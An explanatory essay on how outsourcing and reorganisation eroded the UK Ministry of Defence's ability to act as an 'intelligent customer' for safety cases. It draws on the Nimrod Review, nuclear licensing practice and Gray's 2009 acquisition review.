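# The loss of engineering expertise in the UK Ministry of Defence and the intelligent customer problem

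## Who buys, who builds and who judges safety in UK defence

The Ministry of Defence is the British government department that runs the armed forces and buys their ships, aircraft, vehicles and weapons. Private companies design and build nearly all of this equipment. The company that builds a system usually also writes the argument that it is safe, because the company has the drawings and test results and employs the engineers who made the design choices. The Ministry then has to decide whether to believe the argument, and its own people are at risk if the argument is wrong.

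To make good decisions, the Ministry needs people who understand the engineering. British safety specialists call an organisation that has and uses such people an intelligent customer. The intelligent customer problem arises when a buyer hands so much technical work to its suppliers that it can no longer tell good work from bad. In 2006, the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod patrol aircraft and the fourteen people aboard it over Afghanistan. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who investigated the loss, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the Ministry had accepted the aircraft manufacturer's safety argument without properly questioning it.

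### Four terms

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Test reports alone are not a safety case, because someone still has to explain why those tests are enough. A case made for one use does not cover another. For example, an argument about a helicopter that flies troops over land by day leaves out most of what could go wrong at night over the sea. In British practice, "acceptably" generally means that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), the point past which the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

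*A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, on the website Human Factors 101, dates Britain's first compulsory safety cases to 1984 regulations on major industrial hazards. Nuclear power, the railways and aviation adopted the approach later. It describes a safety case as a way for an organisation to find and control potentially catastrophic hazards before they cause an accident, and to demonstrate this first to itself and then to its regulator. Because the organisation must first satisfy itself, the Ministry has to understand its safety cases even when a contractor writes them. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, called safety cases "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves".

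An aircraft is airworthy if it is fit to fly safely in its approved condition and use. It can leave the factory airworthy and stop being so when a mechanic fits the wrong part, old seals begin to leak, or crews fly it at weights that nobody has analysed. Somebody therefore has to keep judging airworthiness for as long as the fleet flies, which can be a long time. The Nimrods were nearly thirty years old by 1998.

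SQEP stands for "suitably qualified and experienced person" (or "personnel"), the British term for someone competent to do a given safety task. An engineer may be SQEP for approving a repair to a wing but not for assessing flight software, so a headcount of engineers is a poor guide to whether an organisation can judge a particular safety case.

A senior person uses a letter of delegation to pass named safety authority to a subordinate. In the Ministry these letters formed a chain that ran down to the leader of the team responsible for one type of aircraft, and the holder of a letter could approve or refuse a change to that aircraft. Such a chain depends on each holder having a competent supervisor. Haddon-Cave's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction* records that the Nimrod team leader felt "abandoned" after the Ministry removed a tier of senior officers above him.

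### What an intelligent customer can do

The fullest definition of an intelligent customer comes from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses and inspects Britain's civil nuclear sites. The operators of these sites contract out much of their technical work. ONR's guide for inspectors, *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), describes an intelligent customer as an organisation that can understand where and when it needs work done, specify that work, understand and set suitable standards for it, supervise and control it, and review, evaluate and accept the result.

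The same guide also defines an intelligent customer more briefly, as an organisation or individual with the competence "to specify the scope and standard of a required product or service" and then to assess whether the supplier has met the specification. It credits this wording to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but its reference leads to a 2011 OECD report. Jones's *The Intelligent Customer*, a paper from the Canadian nuclear regulator, also attributes the wording to the IAEA, as a definition for newly built reactors. The IAEA's safety standard on leadership and management, which ONR quotes separately, uses the term "informed customer" and requires that the organisation "shall itself retain the competence" to specify and assess.

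The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's general workplace safety regulator, defines the term in *Intelligent customer capability* as having "a clear understanding and knowledge of the product or service being supplied", in proportion to the hazard and the size of the organisation. HSE adds that the capability depends on corporate memory, and therefore on staff turnover and succession planning.

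These versions differ more than they appear to. A buyer could satisfy HSE's wording by knowing a great deal without using that knowledge. The IAEA's wording covers specifying the work at the start of a contract and inspecting it at the end. ONR adds two abilities, noticing that work is necessary before any contract exists and supervising it while it is under way. Both need people who are there all the time, so they are the hardest abilities to buy by the day.

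To see what the five abilities involve in defence, suppose the Army wants its twenty-year-old transport helicopters to fly further, and the manufacturer proposes an extra fuel tank in the cabin.

The customer's first task is to recognise what work is needed. Besides the obvious work on the tank, a competent customer notices that more fuel adds weight, that the extra weight puts more load on the gearbox, and that the existing safety case is based on the old weight. The manufacturer may raise these points, but nobody has yet paid it to look for them. Sometimes the need arises without any new equipment, from a gradual trend in the maintenance records. Haddon-Cave criticised the Ministry for, among other things, not monitoring trends in fuel leaks on the Nimrod.

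Next the Ministry has to specify the work. If it asks the company to "update the safety case", it will get a revised document. The Ministry would do better to ask whether fuel from the new tank or its pipes can reach anything hot enough to ignite it, in flight, on the ground with the engines running, or after a hard landing. Whoever writes that question has to know how crews really use the helicopter, including practices that aren't in the manual and that the manufacturer may not know about.

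Setting standards means deciding how severe a crash the fuel tank must survive without splitting, and how rare a catastrophic failure has to be. Civil aviation rules set these limits for helicopters that carry workers to oil rigs, but those helicopters don't come under enemy fire. Someone on the customer's side has to choose which civil rules to adopt and which to replace, because a company that sets the standard will later be judging its own work.

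The Ministry supervises by sending an engineer to the factory during the work. She checks that the tank on the test rig is the same build as the one meant for the fleet. She reads the list of hazards and asks what evidence the company used to close each one. If she discovers in the third month that the analysts assumed the wrong fuel temperature, the correction might take a week. After delivery, the same discovery could ground the fleet or delay an operation, so many people would want her to be wrong.

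Review and acceptance come at the end. The company's report concludes that the tank is safe. The reviewer checks the evidence and finds that this conclusion depends on mechanics inspecting a certain pipe every fifty flying hours. He knows that they cannot reach the pipe without taking up the cabin floor, and that they will not do this in the field. He must be able to say so and to withhold his signature. ONR does not expect the customer to be able to do the detailed analysis itself, only to know enough to question and challenge it. Most of the argument about the Ministry is over how much knowledge is enough.

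### Where the term came from

Jones writes, without a citation, that ONR coined the term "intelligent customer", also known as "smart buyer", and that it has since gained international acceptance. Human Factors 101, in *The "Intelligent Customer"*, also credits ONR with developing the concept for high-hazard safety. But the Energy Act that sets out ONR's functions dates from 2013, and Human Factors 101 lists intelligent customer capability among the matters on which Haddon-Cave made recommendations to the Ministry in 2009. If nuclear regulators did invent the phrase, they probably did so when they were the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate within HSE.

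The worry behind the phrase "intelligent customer" goes back at least to the 1990s. An early UK government report under the international Convention on Nuclear Safety, written while the Year 2000 computer problem was still a live issue, listed privatisation, staff reductions and "contractorisation" among the main safety matters. In March 1999 HSE sent eleven nuclear inspectors to audit British Energy, which ran nuclear power stations through two licensed companies, to find out whether those companies could still meet their responsibilities as licence holders. In May the inspectors visited some of the key contractors. HSE judged the issues the inspectors raised to be significant over the medium to long term. The inspectors were examining the effects of contracting out at about the time the Ministry was starting a large reorganisation of its own.

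### The roles in a defence project

Five parties have a hand in the safety of a typical piece of military equipment.

| Role | Who fills it | Part in the safety argument |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | A company such as BAE Systems | Designs and builds the system, holds the design data and usually writes the safety case |
| Project team | Ministry staff responsible for one type of equipment | Lets the contracts, supervises the work and accepts or rejects the safety case |
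| Independent adviser | A person or firm, such as QinetiQ, usually paid by the Ministry | Gives an opinion on a safety case that someone else wrote |
| Operating service | Royal Navy, Army or Royal Air Force | Uses the equipment, reports faults and bears the consequences |
| Regulator | For military aircraft, the Military Aviation Authority | Sets rules, audits the other parties and certifies designs |

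BAE Systems and the Ministry's project team drew up the Nimrod safety case, with QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to the extract from Haddon-Cave's report that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre published. The Ministry later created the Military Aviation Authority in response to the report.

The adviser is independent only of whoever wrote the safety case. The Ministry pays its fee and largely decides which questions it answers, so a project team that does not know what to ask will get less from its adviser too. Most of the five abilities therefore have to come from the project team, which also has to meet a budget and a delivery date.

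The regulator, the Military Aviation Authority (2014), described certification in a presentation as assurance that a competent organisation has designed and built a system to a recognised standard. The reason it gave was that badly designed and badly certified modifications were, in its view, at the root of the Nimrod accident. A certificate supports the project team's decision to accept an aircraft, but the team must still make that decision, and make it again whenever the aircraft or its use changes.

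The Ministry holds three of the five roles. It is the customer through its project teams, the operator through the armed services and, for military aviation, the regulator through the Military Aviation Authority, which is part of the same department. No outside body licenses the Ministry to buy and fly combat aircraft, whereas a civil nuclear operator buys and operates under a licence from a regulator outside the company.

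Military gliders are a small example of the arrangement. In July 2017 the Ministry of Defence (2017) replied to a request for papers about the organisation that managed the airworthiness of its gliders. The request cited a December 2013 audit by the Military Aviation Authority and a later advisory letter requiring the organisation to be ready for another full approval audit by 4 December 2015. Two years after auditing another part of the Ministry, the regulator was still demanding a fresh audit before giving full approval. An internal regulator can evidently be strict with its colleagues. But holding back training gliders has less serious consequences than holding back a front-line aircraft during a war, so the episode is weak evidence of what would happen in that case.

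### The organisations, in order

The Procurement Executive bought the Ministry's equipment until the government's Strategic Defence Review of 1998, and the Defence Procurement Agency then replaced it. The Defence Logistics Organisation, under General Sir Sam Cowan from 1 April 1999, supported equipment already in service. Both bodies worked through Integrated Project Teams, which the consultants McKinsey had recommended to the Ministry in February 1998. In 2007 the Ministry merged them into Defence Equipment and Support.

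The work of the Ministry's research establishments passed to the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), which stayed in government, and QinetiQ, which became a company. The Ministry now pays QinetiQ for some expertise that it used to have on its own staff.

### Three views of where the competence should sit

Hardly anyone argues that the Ministry can do without technical judgement. The dispute is over who should supply it.

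Some people want the Ministry to employ its own engineers. They doubt that anyone can question a manufacturer's argument without having done similar work, and they point out that outside experts take their knowledge of past problems with them when their contracts end. Haddon-Cave leaned towards this view when he recommended that safety cases be "home-grown".

Others point out that industry already has the knowledge. The manufacturer designed the system, specialist firms see many more safety cases than any one project team, and a government department struggles to match their pay or variety of work. People who hold this view think the department should buy expertise, including second opinions, and keep a small staff who are good at buying it. Even ONR, which regards direct employment as generally the most secure arrangement, lets operators count some contractors towards the competence they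 must hold.

The remaining view is that independent regulators should judge safety. A project team's engineers work for an organisation that wants the equipment delivered, and a consultant wants the next contract. A regulator that doesn't build, buy or operate the equipment has less reason to ignore problems, and it can be given the power to stop unsafe activity.

Much of the disagreement depends on two questions of fact: how much engineering a reviewer must have done to find the flaw in someone else's argument, and whether a reviewer who finds it will be able to reject the argument.

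## The case for keeping engineers in house

People who want the Ministry to employ its own engineers value those engineers' independence as well as their experience of similar work. They think a reviewer will find it easier to reject a safety argument if her pay and her next job don't depend on the company that wrote it. In the Nimrod Review, Haddon-Cave made much the same case, based mainly on what outsourcing was doing to the armed services.

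### Haddon-Cave's objections to outsourcing

*Two major reports on UK defence acquisition, two contrasting visions of reform*, by the defence analyst Trevor Taylor, compares the Review with a report that Bernard Gray published in the same month, which looked to the private sector for much of the talent that defence needed. Taylor quotes page 565 of the Review, where Haddon-Cave gave four reasons for doubting the "breadth, depth, and scale of outsourcing". Haddon-Cave wrote that outsourcing had become a "habit" that was corroding the services' ability and confidence to think for themselves. It was also undermining their ability to act as intelligent customers. Skilled and experienced people at every level were leaving for industry. Outsourcing was also expensive, and the services might do the work more effectively and cheaply themselves.

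Less obviously, engineers who lack the confidence to use their own judgement can eventually lose the ability to judge. Suppose an RAF engineer can tell whether a repair to a wing is sound, but asks the manufacturer anyway because her predecessors always did and nobody will criticise her for it. After a few years she has forwarded many opinions and formed few of her own, and by then she is right to ask because she can no longer judge the repair reliably herself.

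The loss of engineers can build up in a similar way. If a fuel-systems engineer leaves the service for a supplier, the service can buy back his advice at the supplier's rate, but its junior engineers no longer learn the work by sitting next to him. A manager who compares the price of the contract with the engineer's salary may well conclude that the contract is better value, because the damage appears years later, in contracts that somebody else has to judge. This would explain why Haddon-Cave objected to the scale of outsourcing and not to particular contracts.

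Financial data could settle only the cost objection to outsourcing. Haddon-Cave worded that objection cautiously, writing that in-house work "might" be more effective and economical, and Taylor quotes no figures for it. Even if outsourcing were cheaper every year, the other objections would still stand, because they concern what the customer can no longer do.

In *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, Haddon-Cave listed the outsourcing of work traditionally done by people in uniform as one of three themes of the reorganisation after 1998. He was writing about the services, not the whole Ministry. An engineer in uniform may have spent years among the mechanics who maintain the aircraft, so she is more likely to know that they can't reach a certain pipe. A civilian hired from a design office would also be in-house, but he would have to learn such things.

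According to Taylor, Haddon-Cave also strongly criticised BAE Systems and QinetiQ, and traced harmful consequences to their concern with profit and future business. Supporters of in-house engineering argue that a specialist a company can't keep busy costs it money, so it will eventually move her to other work or let her go, and a customer relying on her has no say. Prospect, a trade union that represents engineers and scientists, warned after the government's Comprehensive Spending Review that cuts to the Ministry's programmes were forcing defence companies to rationalise and lose scientific, engineering and research capability.

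Prospect has its members' jobs to protect, and its complaint applies to government as well. In the same piece it objected that defence civilians "can seemingly be cut without consequence". Experts' jobs are therefore not safe in either the Ministry or a company when spending is cut. But the Ministry can at least choose to keep an underemployed specialist because it will need her in five years, which a company with thin margins can hardly do for its customer.

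Taylor did not expect Haddon-Cave's wider argument to get far. He supposed that the Treasury had received the report coldly, and thought government was too deeply committed to outsourcing and managing by project. He also noted that Haddon-Cave blamed much of the Ministry's trouble on years of reorganisation and diagnosed "change fatigue". Any further change, such as bringing engineering work back from industry on a large scale, would therefore need careful scrutiny.

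### Ten weaknesses in the Ministry's own staffing

Chapter 24 of the Review deals with personnel, and Haddon-Cave began its summary with the sentence "People deliver Airworthiness." The British Armed Forces Federation, a staff association for service personnel, copied the summary onto its *Nimrod Review* page, which gives the list of ten weaknesses in full.

The Ministry undervalued its engineers, diluted their skills and did not require them to have professional status. It had too few trained safety engineers and too few staff overall, and the skills of those it had were fading.

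Other weaknesses included two-year postings and the constant renaming of posts. The Ministry also gave one person two posts at once ("double-hatting"), left posts empty ("gapping"), and rewarded and promoted people for making changes, while the services fought over jobs and roles.

Haddon-Cave listed the decline in the Ministry's ability to act as an intelligent customer as the third of ten weaknesses, but it looks more like a result of the other nine. A department with too few safety engineers, who change jobs every two years and also cover vacant posts, would struggle to judge a contractor's work even if it outsourced very little.

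Two-year postings are a serious problem for a fleet that flies for decades. If one person at a time had been responsible for the Nimrods, with a new person every two years, fifteen people would have held the post in the first thirty years. Each would have spent the first few months learning the aircraft. Because nobody would have stayed longer than two years, each would have needed notes from earlier holders to notice a slow trend, such as an increase in fuel leaks.

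Most of these weaknesses are faults in how the Ministry treated its own staff, and employing those people did not make it an intelligent customer. HSE ties the capability to corporate memory, and a department that moves its engineers every two years builds up little of it. A contractor who has worked on one aircraft for twenty years may well know it better than any officer in the team that supervises him. The case for in-house engineers therefore depends on the Ministry changing how it treats them as well as employing them. Haddon-Cave called for a "New Personnel Strategy" to address each of the ten weaknesses.

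In his 2013 "Piper 25" speech to an oil and gas conference, published by the UK Judiciary, he said that the government had accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations and that many of them were about clarifying responsibility and simplifying process. A department can do both without hiring an engineer or keeping one in post for longer, so the number accepted is weak evidence that the government agreed with his view of outsourcing.

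### How nuclear regulation makes it a duty

With his summary of Chapter 24, Haddon-Cave quotes a 2008 remark by Andrew Macfarlane, a nuclear regulator: "Safety is delivered by people, not paper." Haddon-Cave could only recommend that the Ministry look after its engineers, but British nuclear regulators can treat a licence holder's failure to do so as a breach of its licence.

The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 obliges ONR to attach conditions to each site licence as safety requires. Licence Condition 36, on organisational capability, requires the licensee (the company that holds the licence) to provide and maintain enough money and people to operate the site safely. The licensee must also have adequate arrangements for controlling any change to its structure or resources that may affect safety. It can hire contractors but cannot pass its overall responsibility to them.

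Inspectors still have to decide what "enough people" means, and ONR's guide sets out several linked ideas to help them. The broadest is core safety capability, which means the knowledge, experience and resources that the licensee should keep within its own organisation so that it always controls and oversees nuclear safety. It includes managers and plant operators as well as engineers. As part of this core, the licensee must have a design authority and people who can act as the intelligent customer for contracted work.

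The design authority is the function within the licensee that has the responsibility and knowledge to keep the design sound and the basis for safety valid throughout the life of the plant. Several post holders usually supply that knowledge. Its job differs from an intelligent customer's. In the example of the helicopter with an extra fuel tank, an intelligent customer would judge the work on the tank, while a design authority would know why the original designers set the weight limit where they did and what else on the aircraft depends on it.

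Much of that knowledge starts out with the company that designed the plant, as it does in defence. ONR accepts this for new power stations, where it calls the designer the "Responsible Designer". But the licensee must always treat the designer as an external resource outside its own core, even if the designer stays involved for the whole life of the plant. The licensee also needs a plan for taking on the designer's knowledge. ONR expects the core to grow and the designer's role to shrink as the project goes from design through construction to operation.

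Nuclear regulators accept that the manufacturer knows most at first, but they treat this as a reason for the buyer to start learning rather than to rely on the manufacturer. The equivalent in defence would be a plan, with dates, for the project team to understand an aircraft's design well enough to question BAE Systems about it.

The licensee then has to show which of its people do all this. ONR's *Function and content of the Nuclear Baseline* (2025) covers this step. The baseline records every post or role that could affect nuclear safety, directly or indirectly, at once or years later. It includes roles in running the plant, governance, drafting safety documents and acting as intelligent customer. ONR describes the baseline as a formal expression of the "people safety case", an argument, with evidence, that the organisation has the right staff.

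ONR requires the licensee to show that the people in its baseline can realistically do the work to the required standard and have the capacity to do it. Naming someone for every role is not enough. Planners must therefore apply a "utilisation factor", the proportion of time a person is available after leave, training and sickness. The licensee should reduce this figure further for anyone who also has duties unrelated to nuclear safety. An honest calculation would reveal both double-hatting and gapping.

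A licensee also needs a written policy on intelligent customers and a "make or buy" policy on which work to keep and which to contract out. ONR notes that established licensees may have come to use more contractors without a coherent policy, which is close to what Haddon-Cave meant by a habit. Such licensees have to justify their current use of contractors. Licensees must also identify where they depend on a single person or a single specialised firm, and plan for losing them. When an intelligent customer on a construction project moves on, they must formally hand over to their successor, which is a partial remedy for short postings. ONR treats the board as the ultimate intelligent customer and considers it good practice to train board members for that role.

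Inspectors test all this by asking about particular pieces of contracted work. The licensee has to explain how it decided that it needed outside help, how it arrived at the specification, how it judged the technical quality of the bids, why it chose that contractor, how it monitored the work and how it decided that the result was good enough. Its own people must also be able to lead the presentation of the safety case to the regulator. A manager who had only forwarded the contractor's report would struggle to do this, since the regulator can ask questions that the report doesn't cover.

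Condition 36 applies again when the licensee wants to change its organisation. Before contracting out a major part of its technical capability, the licensee should fully assess the effect, justify the decision and share the assessment with ONR. The board should consider the effect on safety beforehand and monitor what happens afterwards. If the Ministry had worked under such a condition, it would have had to assess the removal of a tier of senior officers above the Nimrod team leader before going ahead. It might still have removed them, but it would have had to record why this was safe, and an outsider could have read the reasons.

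The British approach is not unusual. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association, which works towards common safety standards across its members, says that a licensee "shall maintain, in house, sufficient and competent staff" to specify, manage and evaluate contractors' safety work. The licensee must also always have enough competent staff in house to understand the safety case and how the plant actually works.

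To support this caution, ONR says decisions about contractors contributed directly to problems in building nuclear power stations at Flamanville in France and Olkiluoto in Finland, to the Buncefield oil depot explosion of 2005 and to the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig explosion of 2010. It covers all four cases in one sentence and doesn't explain what part contractors played in each. The list justifies concern about how companies manage contractors, but it can't show that direct employment would have prevented any of these events, and it leaves out projects that used contractors heavily and went well.

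### Contractors who count as staff

ONR wants a nuclear licensee's core staff to be directly employed "where possible", but it lets licensees that prefer other arrangements include staff on secondment from a parent company and selected "embedded contractors". Embedded contractors go through the licensee's own induction and competence checks, train and work under its arrangements, and fit into its established culture. They need no more supervision than employees, and they can act as the intelligent customer.

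ONR sets conditions for licensees that use staff from a parent company. The licensee must have formal arrangements that give it access to enough competent staff at all times. Those staff must not be able to return to the parent company, alone or as a group, unless there are arrangements to maintain the capability without them. The licensee should also be able to justify its balance of employees and non-employees.

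The strictest nuclear regime in Britain lets someone employed by another company decide whether a contractor's work is good enough, so it is hard to argue that only direct employees can do this job. An "in house" engineer is better defined as one who works inside the organisation and under its control for as long as it needs them. An employment contract is the most reliable way to arrange this, but a long secondment on the right terms could also work.

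The concession is narrow. It would not cover the plant's designer, or a consultant who comes in for three weeks to review one safety case using their own firm's methods. On this view, QinetiQ's independent advice on the Nimrod project could not have replaced competence in the project team, but an engineer from an outside firm who had worked in that team for five years might have supplied some of it.

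Haddon-Cave's objections apply to an embedded engineer to differing degrees. Because she is there every day, the organisation can think for itself with her help and act as an intelligent customer. But her presence does nothing to reverse the drain of people to industry, and may speed it up if officers see that they can leave, join a firm and come back to the same desk on better pay. ONR's conditions also cover competence and continuity much more fully than independence. An embedded engineer may hesitate to reject the work of a company that could be her employer's next client. An officer who hopes to work in industry after his last posting might hesitate too, so direct employment reduces this problem but does not remove it.

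### What a shortage of reviewers does

A customer can have a competent reviewer and still accept most of a safety case on trust. Suppose a contractor delivers a safety case with 100 hazards, and a competent engineer needs 4 hours to check the evidence for each one. The project team has one such engineer, who can spend 8 hours a week on reviews, so she needs 50 weeks to check them all. The equipment is due in service in 10 weeks, which gives her time to check only 20.

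The share of hazards that she can check is the time she has divided by the time she needs:

(10 weeks × 8 hours) ÷ (100 hazards × 4 hours) = 80 ÷ 400 = 20 per cent

A reviewer with 80 hours to check 100 hazards can examine 20 properly and accept the other 80 on trust. Or she can spend 48 minutes on each, which may be enough to confirm that the evidence exists but not to judge whether it is any good. A sensible reviewer would probably pick the 20 that the contractor rated most serious, so a fuel leak the contractor wrongly rated as minor would go unchecked. Neither approach leaves time to think about hazards that aren't on the list.

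The result doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. If she is experienced enough to need only 2 hours per hazard, she still checks only 40 of the 100. If the Ministry gives her no other duties, she has exactly the 400 hours she needs only if she works 40 hours every week, with no leave, training or illness. At 70 per cent utilisation, she has 28 hours a week, or 280 in all, and checks 70 hazards. In each case, the role of safety case reviewer would look filled on an organisation chart.

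Supporters of in-house engineering can argue from this example that the reviewer should have started 40 weeks earlier. An engineer who works 8 hours a week for all 50 weeks can check each hazard as the contractor closes it and send bad work back while it is still cheap to fix. Supporters of outsourcing can reply that a consulting firm could send five people full time and complete the same 400 hours in two weeks. That would provide enough hours, but the consultants could judge the work properly only if they already knew the equipment and how crews use it, or could learn this quickly. Somebody in the Ministry would still have to read their report and act on it.

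### How much is enough?

The most practical objection to keeping engineers in house is that nobody can say how many are enough. ONR's guide uses words such as "sufficient", "adequate" and "proportionate" but gives no number or formula. The licensee writes and justifies its own baseline. Haddon-Cave's summary describes shortage, dilution and decline but doesn't specify what the right level would have been. An official who has to find savings can calculate exactly how much ten engineering posts cost, but the engineers can only tell him that losing those posts makes something bad more likely. He may suspect that any profession would say the same about its own jobs.

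Part of the reply is that officials can work out the size of a review team from its tasks, as in the example. If a project team knows roughly how many safety cases and modifications it will receive in a year, how long a proper check takes and how much time its staff have available, it can estimate how much it will have to accept without checking. The figures would be rough, but the official could see from them how much checking he would give up to save the money. He could decide that checking 40 per cent of the hazards is acceptable for a training aid but not for an aircraft.

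The baseline also helps when nobody knows the right number of posts. An organisation that has recorded what posts it has and what each is for can at least see when it is losing them. Judging whether six people can still do what eight did last year is easier than working out how many an ideal organisation would have. Inspectors can add direct evidence by picking a contract and asking the customer to explain it. If the team can't say why it chose a specification, it has too little competence, however many people it has.

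These methods have limits. The four hours per hazard in the example is itself an expert judgement, so the Ministry would need some competent engineers to estimate how many it needs. An organisation that draws up its baseline after ten years of cuts may record the damage as normal. Inspectors who ask about a contract learn how well the customer handled work it knew it needed. They have less evidence of whether the customer can recognise that new work is needed, the first ability in ONR's definition, because the needs it missed produced no contracts.

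The objection makes the in-house view hard to defend in a budget meeting, though it does not refute it. In nuclear power, an outside inspector can insist on a justification before posts are cut, whereas in the Ministry the people who want the saving and the people who would have to object to it work for the same department. Supporters also have to accept openly that if the Ministry keeps enough reviewers to check a whole safety case in ten weeks, it will have more than it needs for much of the rest of the year.

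## The case for buying expertise from industry

A firm that reviews safety cases for many customers can keep its reviewers busy all year, which a single project team can rarely do. Suppose a team receives one large safety case every three years, and a specialist needs 400 hours to check it. If she has 28 useful hours a week, or about 4,370 over the three years, the team needs 9 per cent of her time. A firm with ten such customers would use more than 90 per cent. She would also see ten safety cases in the time that a government engineer on one team saw one. The Ministry could share a specialist among its own teams, so the argument is strongest for rare specialisms that the whole department seldom needs.

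People who would rather buy expertise also doubt that government engineers can come to know a design as well as the people who made it. A Ministry engineer who wants to repeat a stress calculation has to ask the manufacturer for the data, and if she only reads the manufacturer's calculation, she still depends on the company. A Ministry team that checks the company's work costs money, can add weeks to each decision, and has to recruit from the same market as the companies on civil service pay. Supporters of buying expertise would rather spend the money on a well-written contract that penalises the company for bad work.

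### McKinsey and Smart Procurement

The Ministry's turn towards business methods owes a lot to McKinsey. Haddon-Cave writes in *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* that the Ministry hired the firm in December 1997 because of "serious failings" in how it developed and bought major systems. McKinsey reported in February 1998, and its seven main recommendations included Integrated Project Teams, a revised process for the early stages of a project, and powerful incentives for industry.

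McKinsey estimated that its changes would cut procurement time by 30 to 45 per cent and through-life costs (the cost of buying, running and supporting equipment until disposal) by 30 per cent. It also expected to save £150–290 million a year on parts and services, £33–51 million on everyday items, and £35–50 million by cutting the procurement organisation's running costs by a fifth, a total of £218–391 million a year. Haddon-Cave thought it "little wonder" that some people greeted the report with enthusiasm.

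The government made McKinsey's recommendations a central part of the Strategic Defence Review and called the resulting programme Smart Procurement, later Smart Acquisition. Some of the ideas then spread from buying new equipment to supporting equipment already in service. *Review of Acquisition for the Secretary of State for Defence* (Gray, 2009) lists the programme's original aims for support, which included managing risk "as far as is possible, within the private sector" and outsourcing storage and distribution wherever possible. Haddon-Cave blamed the upheaval after 1998 for weakening airworthiness, but he accepted that procurement reform was long overdue.

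The programme's success is disputed. In 2004 MPs concluded that it had failed "on almost all counts" to deliver equipment "faster, cheaper, better", according to the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Gambling on 'Efficiency'* (2017). The cost of the 20 largest projects had risen by £3.1 billion in 2002–03. Gray's assessment was more favourable, finding that Smart projects had roughly kept to the cost forecast at their main approval, while other projects had exceeded theirs by about 21 per cent. Smart projects also overran their approved timetables by 13 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for other projects.

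Gray's comparison probably makes Smart Procurement look better than it was. The 20 Smart projects in his cost figures cost an average of £155 million, against £1,157 million for the other 29, and small projects are usually easier to control. He also counted only projects that were more than three-quarters complete. A project that began after 1998 could reach that point by 2009 only if it was fairly short or going fairly well, so some of the worst delays may be missing. Taylor pointed out that Gray had some responsibility for Smart Acquisition, as a former adviser to the defence secretary George Robertson.

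### What Gray thought was wrong

In 2008 John Hutton, a later defence secretary, asked Gray to review acquisition. Gray worked with a team from L.E.K. Consulting and published the review in October 2009. He found that the average programme took 80 per cent longer than estimated at first approval, a delay of about five years, and cost 40 per cent more, an increase of about £300 million.

Gray blamed incentives more than individuals. The Army, Navy and Air Force compete for money, so each has a reason to underestimate what its equipment will cost, and the Ministry almost never cancels an order. When the bills exceed the year's budget, the Ministry slows all its projects down. Teams in industry and government then spend longer on each project, and old equipment stays in service longer. He put the waste at between £900 million and £2.2 billion a year.

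He gave MPs an example in the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). Less than six months after signing a £3.7 billion contract to build two aircraft carriers, the Ministry slowed the work by two years, which added £1.5 billion to the cost.

Gray also thought the Ministry's buyers were no match for the companies they dealt with. Staff at Defence Equipment and Support told his team they felt "outgunned" in negotiations. Leaders of large projects had spent an average of less than two years in post, down from about three in 2003. Until shortly before the review, the Ministry did not require outside commercial lawyers to examine large contracts before they were signed. British Airways, by comparison, could run a competition for a $5 billion aircraft order with about 20 people and choose a winner within 12 months. The comparison is limited, because an airline buys a type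 of aircraft that a civil regulator certifies and other airlines also fly, while the Ministry often buys things that nobody has built before.

Low pay was part of Gray's explanation. Project managers and financial controllers earned less at the Ministry than in similar private-sector jobs, and one senior official told Gray's team that he could not hire the skills he needed on public pay scales. Gray called the low pay a false economy, because £14 billion a year was at stake and better people could work in smaller teams. In 2023 he still thought the government was unlikely to match defence contractors' expertise in contract negotiations.

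But low pay is primarily a reason to raise pay. It supports outsourcing only if the Treasury refuses to let the Ministry compete for staff, and from 2014 the Treasury gave it some freedom to compete. Gray's evidence was also mostly about managers and finance staff. He wanted more engineering skill too, but he gave no figures for what a safety engineer could earn elsewhere.

The French example in his own review suggests the opposite. France's procurement agency, the DGA, had deliberately kept enough engineers to support its project teams. French projects slipped by an average of 1.5 months a year, against 6 months in Britain. The French figures were unaudited, and France had a long-term defence budget fixed in law, so the difference can't all be credited to its engineers. But the comparison shows that a country can keep engineers in government without its projects slipping more than Britain's.

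### A company to run procurement

Gray's remedy was a government-owned, contractor-operated body, or GoCo, in which the government keeps the assets and sets the objectives while a private company manages the organisation for a fee. The Ministry already had a GoCo at the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which private companies had run since 1993. Its turnover in 2007 was £767 million, and it paid its operators £59 million in dividends, about 8 per cent of turnover. The Ministry team that managed the contract told Gray's team that recent experience had been very positive, though the Ministry team was responsible for making the contract work.

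Gray wanted the Ministry to turn Defence Equipment and Support into a GoCo unless it could produce a credible alternative within 12 months. The operator would have managed contracts, scrutinised work and approved invoices, rather like a quantity surveyor on a building project. It would have controlled less than £1 billion a year in running costs, while the Ministry paid suppliers about £12 billion.

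On running costs of £1 billion, a dividend at the Atomic Weapons Establishment's rate would come to about £77 million a year. If Gray's estimate of the waste was right, the operator could have covered that by removing a tenth of it. But Gray himself attributed most of the waste to the armed forces ordering more than the Ministry could afford, and a better manager at Defence Equipment and Support would still face that problem. Gray's answer was that a contract would put a price on every change of mind. He told MPs in 2023 that he had wanted the GoCo to make it "painful for Main Building [the Ministry's headquarters] to change its mind". In 2009 he had put at least as much weight on bringing in talent.

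### Why the competition failed

The Ministry of Defence's *Independent review of Defence Acquisition published* (2009) accepted Gray's two main themes, but ministers refused to part-privatise Defence Equipment and Support, as Defence IQ's *UK Government Rejects Proposal to Part-Privatise Procurement Agency* reported. The proposal came back in 2011, the year Gray took charge of the organisation.

The National Audit Office's *Reforming defence acquisition* (2015) reports that the Ministry then compared the GoCo with a trading fund, which is a public body financed by charges to its customers, and with a public body that would contract with a private partner for support. The Ministry chose the GoCo because it expected that option to bring the greatest benefits, although it also judged it the riskiest to carry out. It pursued the plan from 2012 until December 2013, when it ended the competition.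 By then it had spent £33 million and two and a half years on the wider reform programme.

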